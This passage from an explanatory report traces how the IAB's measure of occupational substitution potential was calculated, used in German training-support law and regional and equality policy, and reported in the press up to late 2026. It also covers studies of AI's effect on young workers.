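- Develop new methods for describing the skills that occupations, industries and regions require.
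- Bring technology developers closer to the people responsible for training, and have education researchers accompany publicly funded technology research.

Most of this advice does not depend on the substitution potentials. The team wanted fewer apprenticeship occupations because highly specialised graduates are more at risk of unemployment and temporary contracts. They also wanted shared places of learning because apprentices in firms without modern machines might otherwise fall behind. Since 2018, apprentices in the metalworking industry had been able to take optional extra modules on subjects such as 3D printing, but each firm in effect set the content, which made the certificates less useful elsewhere.

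Dengler drew more directly on the updated figures. Because knowledge was becoming outdated faster, Dengler argued, firms could no longer rely mainly on young people to bring in new skills, and both low-skilled and skilled workers would have to keep learning throughout their careers. Besides computer skills, training should teach people to cooperate and organise themselves. It should also cover different ways of making a product, so that knowledge of traditional methods would survive. Dengler cited a projection that digitalisation would eliminate 1.5 million jobs by 2035 and create about as many.

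Both statements to the commission came too late to affect the 2018 bill.

### Use in the states and in equality policy

The social policy committee of the Rhineland-Palatinate state parliament discussed the new act on 17 January 2019 at the request of the Social Democrats. The state's social minister promised to give the members the IAB study. Later that month the Ministerium für Soziales, Arbeit, Gesundheit und Demografie Rheinland-Pfalz (2019) sent it to them with a short letter, without drawing any conclusions from it. The act was already in force, so members received the figures as information about a decision the Bundestag had taken.

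In their October 2018 regional report, *Digitalisierung in den Bundesländern*, Dengler, Matthes and Wydra-Somaggio found that the share of employees in the high band had risen in every state, while the order of the states had hardly changed. Rhineland-Palatinate was slightly above the national average. Much of the difference between states comes from manufacturing, which employed 25.6 percent of workers in Saarland but only 7.7 percent in Berlin. The kinds of manufacturing jobs also differ, with 64 percent of the industry's employees in the high band in Saarland, compared with 45 percent in Berlin.

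The researchers suggested that a state government could, for example, improve digital infrastructure in poorer regions and help older workers to train. They also warned that low wages discourage firms from investing in technology, which can widen the wage gap between regions. Even a state with a low share in the high band therefore had reason to act. The IAB's regional offices produced similar reports for single states, including *Immer mehr Tätigkeiten werden durch Digitalisierung ersetzbar* (Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche 2018) for Saxony-Anhalt.

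In 2020, Dengler and Matthes wrote an expert report for the federal government's Third Gender Equality Report. Substitution potentials are relevant to equality because women and men tend to work in different occupations. Many women work in health and social occupations, where the potential is low, and many men work in manufacturing, where it is high. However, many women also work in office occupations, where the potential is fairly high.

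### Occupations and individual workers

An occupation's average substitution potential is a poor guide to which person needs training. The ZEW and BIBB researchers' points about differences within occupations therefore matter more once people use the figures to argue for a law under which the Federal Employment Agency decides about individual employees.

In the regional report, for example, insurance clerks have a substitution potential of 75 percent, insurance specialists with further training 58 percent, and graduates in insurance management 38 percent. The IAB treats these groups as separate occupations, but it assigns the same 75 percent to a clerk who spends the week on standard applications and one who mostly sorts out difficult claims, although the first may need training much sooner. In the memorandum, the government used even coarser figures, such as 60 percent for business services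 as a whole.

A high potential also does not show what a person should learn. Matthes and her co-authors effectively conceded this in their statement to the commission. They wrote that existing research on future skills was too general to determine the content of courses, so they called for new methods of describing the skills required. They also doubted that everyone would need to program, and argued that people cannot learn problem-solving apart from a particular subject. The statement limits what they were claiming, though it was not a reply to the objection. They recommended the potentials as a guide to occupations, industries and regions, and did not propose using them to select individuals.

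In its 2018 bill, the government strengthened the Federal Employment Agency's advice to employees and firms, and wrote that advice for people about to lose their jobs should start from their own abilities and interests. It expected up to 420,000 advice sessions a year. An adviser who asks what tasks someone does can take into account how their job differs from the average for the occupation. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, only about a third of people without a vocational qualification took part in training, compared with two thirds of graduates. Together with the high substitution potentials of helper occupations, this gap is a stronger argument for helping low-skilled workers than the potentials alone.

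In 2023 the government removed the condition altogether. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Aus- und Weiterbildungsförderung* (2023) opens with climate neutrality and digitalisation, and adds that the energy crisis and supply problems were speeding up the change. According to the IAB's statement on the bill, employees would no longer need to have tasks affected by structural change or be training for a shortage occupation. The government also cut the waiting period after a qualification or earlier funded course from four years to two, and simplified the support with fixed rates. The Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2023) wrote that the law was meant to make employees and firms more willing to take up training. IAB's *Reform der Weiterbildungsförderung Beschäftigter nach § 82 des Dritten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch* notes that it was also meant to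 honour agreements from the National Skills Strategy. Since the new rules took effect in 2024, employees have been able to get support under section 82 whether or not a machine could do their work.

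## Press coverage and Matthes's public explanations, 2015 to 2026

Substitution potentials kept rising while the government was dropping replaceable tasks as a condition for training support. Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus (2024), in *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt*, calculated that 38 percent of employees were in the high band in 2022, up from 34 percent in 2019. The IAB summed up each of its four reports in a subtitle:

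| Published | Technology of | Employees in the high band | Share | Subtitle, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2013 | 4.4 million | 15 percent | In hardly any occupation are people fully replaceable |
| 2018 | 2016 | 7.9 million | 25 percent | Few occupational profiles keep pace with digitalisation |
| 2021 | 2019 | 11.3 million | 34 percent | Machines could increasingly automate more complex tasks too |
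| 2024 | 2022 | 13.0 million | 38 percent | The highly skilled above all are feeling digitalisation more strongly |

### The results for 2019 and 2022

The share of employees in the low band fell from 40 percent in 2013 to 25 percent in 2019 and 21 percent in 2022. The new technologies of 2019 included simulations that compare production or financing plans, and data analysis that lets machines make decisions on their own. By 2022 the main new technology was generative AI, which produces text, images and program code.

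Since 2019, average substitution potential had risen most in expert occupations, by almost 10 percentage points to 36 percent. It rose by 5 points to 50 percent in specialist occupations and by 3.5 points to 62 percent in occupations for skilled workers. In helper occupations it stayed at about 57 percent, allowing for a revision of the occupational classification. Skilled workers now had the highest average, and experts still had by far the lowest. The subtitle about the highly skilled therefore describes the change since 2019 and does not mean that graduates had become the most replaceable.

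The substitution potential of software developers rose by about 30 percentage points because programs could now write code. It rose from 20 to 40 percent for journalists and writers and from 50 to 88 percent for fashion designers. The raters judged that machines could do every core task of a dubbing actor. But the potential stayed the same in about half of the occupations, and in a few it fell. For cemetery workers it fell from 60 to 44 percent because trimming hedges and clearing snow had become core tasks.

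Grienberger and colleagues found almost no occupation that generative AI could take over completely, partly because it could not yet argue systematically or recognise connections. That judgement no longer fits the systems of 2026. The IAB recalculates the potentials for every third year, so the next figures should cover 2025 and, with the usual delay, appear in about 2027. The figures available in the 2026 debates therefore predate most of the technology under discussion.

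The researchers also noticed that people were talking less about unemployment and more about whether machines could make up for a shortage of skilled workers. Grienberger and colleagues warned against expecting too much of this, because firms do not use all of the substitution potential. They thought the shortage of IT specialists might even get worse as demand for AI systems grew.

### From subtitles to headlines

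The 2015 subtitle was reassuring, and Dengler and Matthes added in the abstract that occupations were very unlikely to disappear completely. Both statements could easily be true, because an occupation is fully replaceable only if machines can do every core task, and few occupations met that condition in 2013 or in 2022. They remained true while the share of employees in the high band more than doubled, so they are a limited guide to what the figures show.

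In 2018 Dengler and Matthes gave their IAB report a subtitle about how slowly occupations change. The day after its release, the left-wing daily Junge Welt ran *Studie* (2018) under the headline "Computer fressen Arbeitsplätze" ("Computers devour jobs"), which presents a technical possibility as something already happening. The text below it was much closer to the report. The newspaper wrote that computers can largely do the work of about 7.9 million employees, who face the "risk" that more than 70 percent of the tasks in their occupation could be automated. It also reported the caveat that the figures describe only what is technically feasible. Its one real error was to apply the finding to these employees' own work, when the IAB had counted everyone in the occupations concerned.

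The article shows that a newspaper could keep the caveat and still print an alarming headline, but one article cannot show how the German press as a whole covered the figures.

The IAB's own language was not always careful either. The 2015 committee answers referred to "substitution risks", and the institute later titled a chart of the three bands *Betroffenheit der sozialversicherungspflichtig Beschäftigten vom Substituierbarkeitspotenzial der Berufe*, in which employees are "affected" by a potential. The 2024 subtitle goes further by referring to people feeling the effects of digitalisation. They can feel these only if something has happened to their work, which the measure does not cover. Kuhn and Seibert (2025), also of the IAB, wrote in the subtitle of a regional report for Berlin and Brandenburg that AI had made many expert tasks "replaceable". This is accurate if readers know that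 the word refers to feasibility, but most newspaper readers probably do not.

### The Job-Futuromat

The IAB also runs a website, the Job-Futuromat, where anyone can look up an occupation's substitution potential and other information about it. Grienberger and colleagues recommend looking at occupations one by one, because the differences between them often disappear in averages.

Writers who used the Job-Futuromat could report a percentage for a named occupation instead of a share of the workforce. This is closer to what the researchers measure and avoids the arbitrary 70 percent cutoff. But it also creates a new risk that readers will take the percentage of automatable tasks as a measure of how dispensable a person is.

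iwd's *Mensch oder Maschine* (2019) is an example. The iwd is the news service of the German Economic Institute (IW) in Cologne, which is close to employers. It reported that robots could replace certain occupations "100 percent", including mechatronics technicians, bakers and cashiers. A value of 100 percent means only that the coders answered yes for every core task in the database.

The iwd did correct the impression, adding that new technology often replaces single tasks rather than whole occupations. It also noted that, "Futuromat or no Futuromat", the number of apprenticeships on offer in promising technical occupations had risen by up to 50 percent since 2013.

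Six years later, the Ludwigshafen employment research institute IBE used the site for a first impression of IT occupations in its article *Beschäftigungseffekte der Digitalisierung und KI* (2025). The article gave values from 36 percent for IT managers to 86 percent for IT system electronics technicians. It then called tasks with many standardised processes "endangered" (*gefährdet*), which is a prediction about what employers will do with machines, although the percentages only describe what machines can do.

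### "A big misunderstanding"

Matthes has argued publicly for years that machines take over tasks, occupations adapt, and people need training to keep up. An early version of this argument appears in the slides for a September 2020 talk, *Digitalisierung und Gleichstellung am Arbeitsmarkt*, which described the substitution potential as a snapshot of technical feasibility. She compared 1964 with 2016 to show that fears of job losses are not new. She argued that work also changes and new work emerges, giving data scientists and interface designers as examples of new occupations. She also argued that technology alone does not determine the outcome, because people can negotiate how they use it.

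Matthes also reported in the talk that between 2013 and 2016, employment grew about 1.3 percentage points less among women, and 0.9 points less among men, for every additional 10 points of substitution potential. When she controlled for age, schooling, nationality and working hours, the differences shrank to about 0.8 points for women and 0.6 for men. She also pointed out that many new jobs are in occupations with a low potential, which often pay worse and employ more women, so the new jobs may be worse than the ones they replace.

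In November 2024, Matthes discussed on ZEVEDI's podcast *Digital transformation of work* (2024) what remains the core of an occupation under constant change, and whether people should still expect to spend their whole lives in one occupation. On 23 March 2026, she wrote in the institute's online magazine that almost all existing occupations have a future if they change and adapt their tasks to new technology (Matthes, 2026).

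The headline of Matthes's best-known recent interview omits that condition. In Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Arbeitsmarktforscherin über KI*, published on 27 July 2026, Rebekka Wiese quoted her as saying that the disappearance of occupations is "ein großes Missverständnis", a big misunderstanding. The Brandenburg daily MOZ ran the same interview. Both papers introduced it by asking which career young people should choose if AI will soon replace so many jobs. They took that forecast as settled, but the substitution potentials cannot support it.

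The IAB's data support what Matthes said about occupations. Between 2019 and 2022, more than 280 occupations joined the official list and only about 40 left it, most because they had changed so much that they needed a new name. One of the 40, the information electronics technician, merged with a related occupation.

However, this partly reflects how occupations are counted, because an occupation that changes beyond recognition is treated as renamed rather than lost. An occupation can also survive with a fraction of its former workforce. People who worry about AI are mostly worried about jobs, and the survival of occupations is weak evidence of how many there will be.

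In January 2026 Matthes argued in another article that low-skilled people could become tomorrow's skilled workers, since many have high or very high competences. But by the IAB's figures, a helper who qualifies as a skilled worker moves, on average, into an occupation with a slightly higher substitution potential. The case for such training therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as the shortage of skilled workers.

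### Objections to the counts

*Arbeitswelt 4.0* (Stettes, Arntz and colleagues, 2017) is a collection of short essays with different views, to which Dengler also contributed. In it, Oliver Stettes of the IW called it idle to discuss how informative estimates of replaceable jobs are, because they are all forecasts of what could happen. This is a fair objection to Frey and Osborne's estimate. Stettes also referred to the substitution potentials as probabilities, but they are about existing technology, so the objection does not fit them.

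He then ran his own test using the IAB's measure. Even among helpers, where he would have expected losses first, he saw no downward trend in employment. This is weak evidence because helpers and skilled workers had almost the same average potential in 2013. Comparing occupations with high and low potentials is a better test. Matthes and her colleagues later did this and found slower growth where the potential was high.

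Stettes also doubted the policy conclusion. He argued that legal rights to training draw attention to formal courses and away from learning at work, which research suggests is more effective for older employees. The 2018 act had this bias, since it funded only courses that lasted more than four weeks and took place outside the firm. Stettes objected to the form of the training, and his argument could be consistent with Matthes's general advice that people should keep learning.

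In the same collection, Melanie Arntz and two ZEW colleagues repeated the ZEW team's point that counts by occupation exaggerate the danger. Frey and Osborne, for example, had given a typical construction worker a 71 percent risk, regardless of how much construction workers' tasks differ.

Bennet Krebs of BIBB wants researchers to ask whether AI replaces tasks or helps people do them better. Under the IAB's yes-or-no coding, a tool that makes a nurse or an engineer twice as productive might not change the substitution potential.

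### Young workers and AI in 2026

The IAB published a more direct test of whether AI is costing jobs on 13 October 2026. *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (2026) has a cautious subtitle, "all-clear with reservations". The researchers compared full-time employment since 2022 in occupations that AI affects strongly with employment in less affected ones, by age group. According to the press release, *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), the strongly affected occupations did better overall:

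| Age group | Employment growth in strongly affected occupations, compared with less affected ones |
|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| 30 to 39 | almost 6 points higher |
| 40 to 64 | about 5 points higher |

For people in their twenties, the link between AI and falling employment was not statistically significant, but it had grown stronger over time. The weak economy appeared to matter more. Employment of young people in occupations in struggling sectors fell by 4.2 percent between 2022 and 2025. Oliver Schlenker, one of the researchers, concluded that AI had probably played a rather minor role. The 4.2 percent is not directly comparable with the 1.2 points, however, because it is a decline within one group of occupations, while the 1.2 points are a gap between two groups.

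The results support Matthes's claim that AI is not wiping out occupations. They are less helpful in answering the newspapers' question about what young people should do, because an occupation can grow while firms hire fewer beginners. Industrial robots had already affected young people's entry into German manufacturing more than they affected the jobs of existing workers. Training for employees does little to help people who have not been hired.

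The results also do not show that AI created jobs for older workers, because employment in office and graduate occupations may have been growing for other reasons.

The study ranks occupations by how strongly AI affects them, not by substitution potential, so it also does not test the 38 percent figure. Graduate occupations are more affected by AI than others on average, while expert occupations have the lowest average substitution potential. Yet the study's clearest warning signs were in manufacturing and in non-graduate occupations, where young people's employment developed worse the more AI affected their occupation. Manufacturing occupations also have the highest substitution potential, at 88 percent in 2022. The overlap may be a coincidence, but it is a reason for the IAB to check whether substitution potential, its older measure, predicts where young people's employment develops worse.

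Low use of AI may partly explain the calm. IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) cites a 2025 IAB survey in which 24 percent of firms used generative AI and another 9 percent planned to. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so the share of employees in firms with generative AI is probably higher than 24 percent. Even so, a study that ends in 2025 covers an early stage of AI use. Arntz, now the IAB's deputy director, said that greater exposure to AI need not mean weaker employment, but that researchers should keep watching beyond 2025.

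News organisations took very different headlines from the same results:

- The agency report pressetext's *KI ist in Deutschland bislang kein Jobkiller* (2026) kept only the reassuring half in its headline.
- The broadcaster ntv wrote of "indications" that AI was making it harder to start a career, in *Studie liefert Hinweise auf erschwerten Berufseinstieg durch KI* (2026).
- RTL's *Berufseinstieg erschwert* (2026) presented the effect as a fact, with the headline that AI "hits young people in Germany".

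Of the three, ntv came closest to the IAB's findings. RTL presented a statistically insignificant link as a definite cause, although it noted in its introduction, identical to ntv's, that the data did not yet confirm people's fears for most age groups. A month earlier, ntv had put the words "Lost generation?" above an interview with Schlenker, Lohner's *Wie stark KI Berufseinsteiger unter Druck setzt* (2026). In it, Schlenker explained why beginners should not panic.

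The ifo Institute in Munich gave a more pessimistic assessment in November. Under a headline saying that people starting their careers "suffer", the *Rhein-Zeitung* (2026) reported that ifo saw the first effects of AI on the labour market but no mass replacement of workers. The two institutes agree on that last point and differ mainly in how much weight they give to the signs of trouble among young people.

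The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the federal government, also consulted the IAB while preparing its annual report. On 19 November 2026 the institute posted its contribution, *Zur Entwicklung des deutschen Arbeitsmarkts, der Arbeitskräfteallokation und den Auswirkungen der KI*, which covers the labour market, how workers move between jobs, and the effects of AI.
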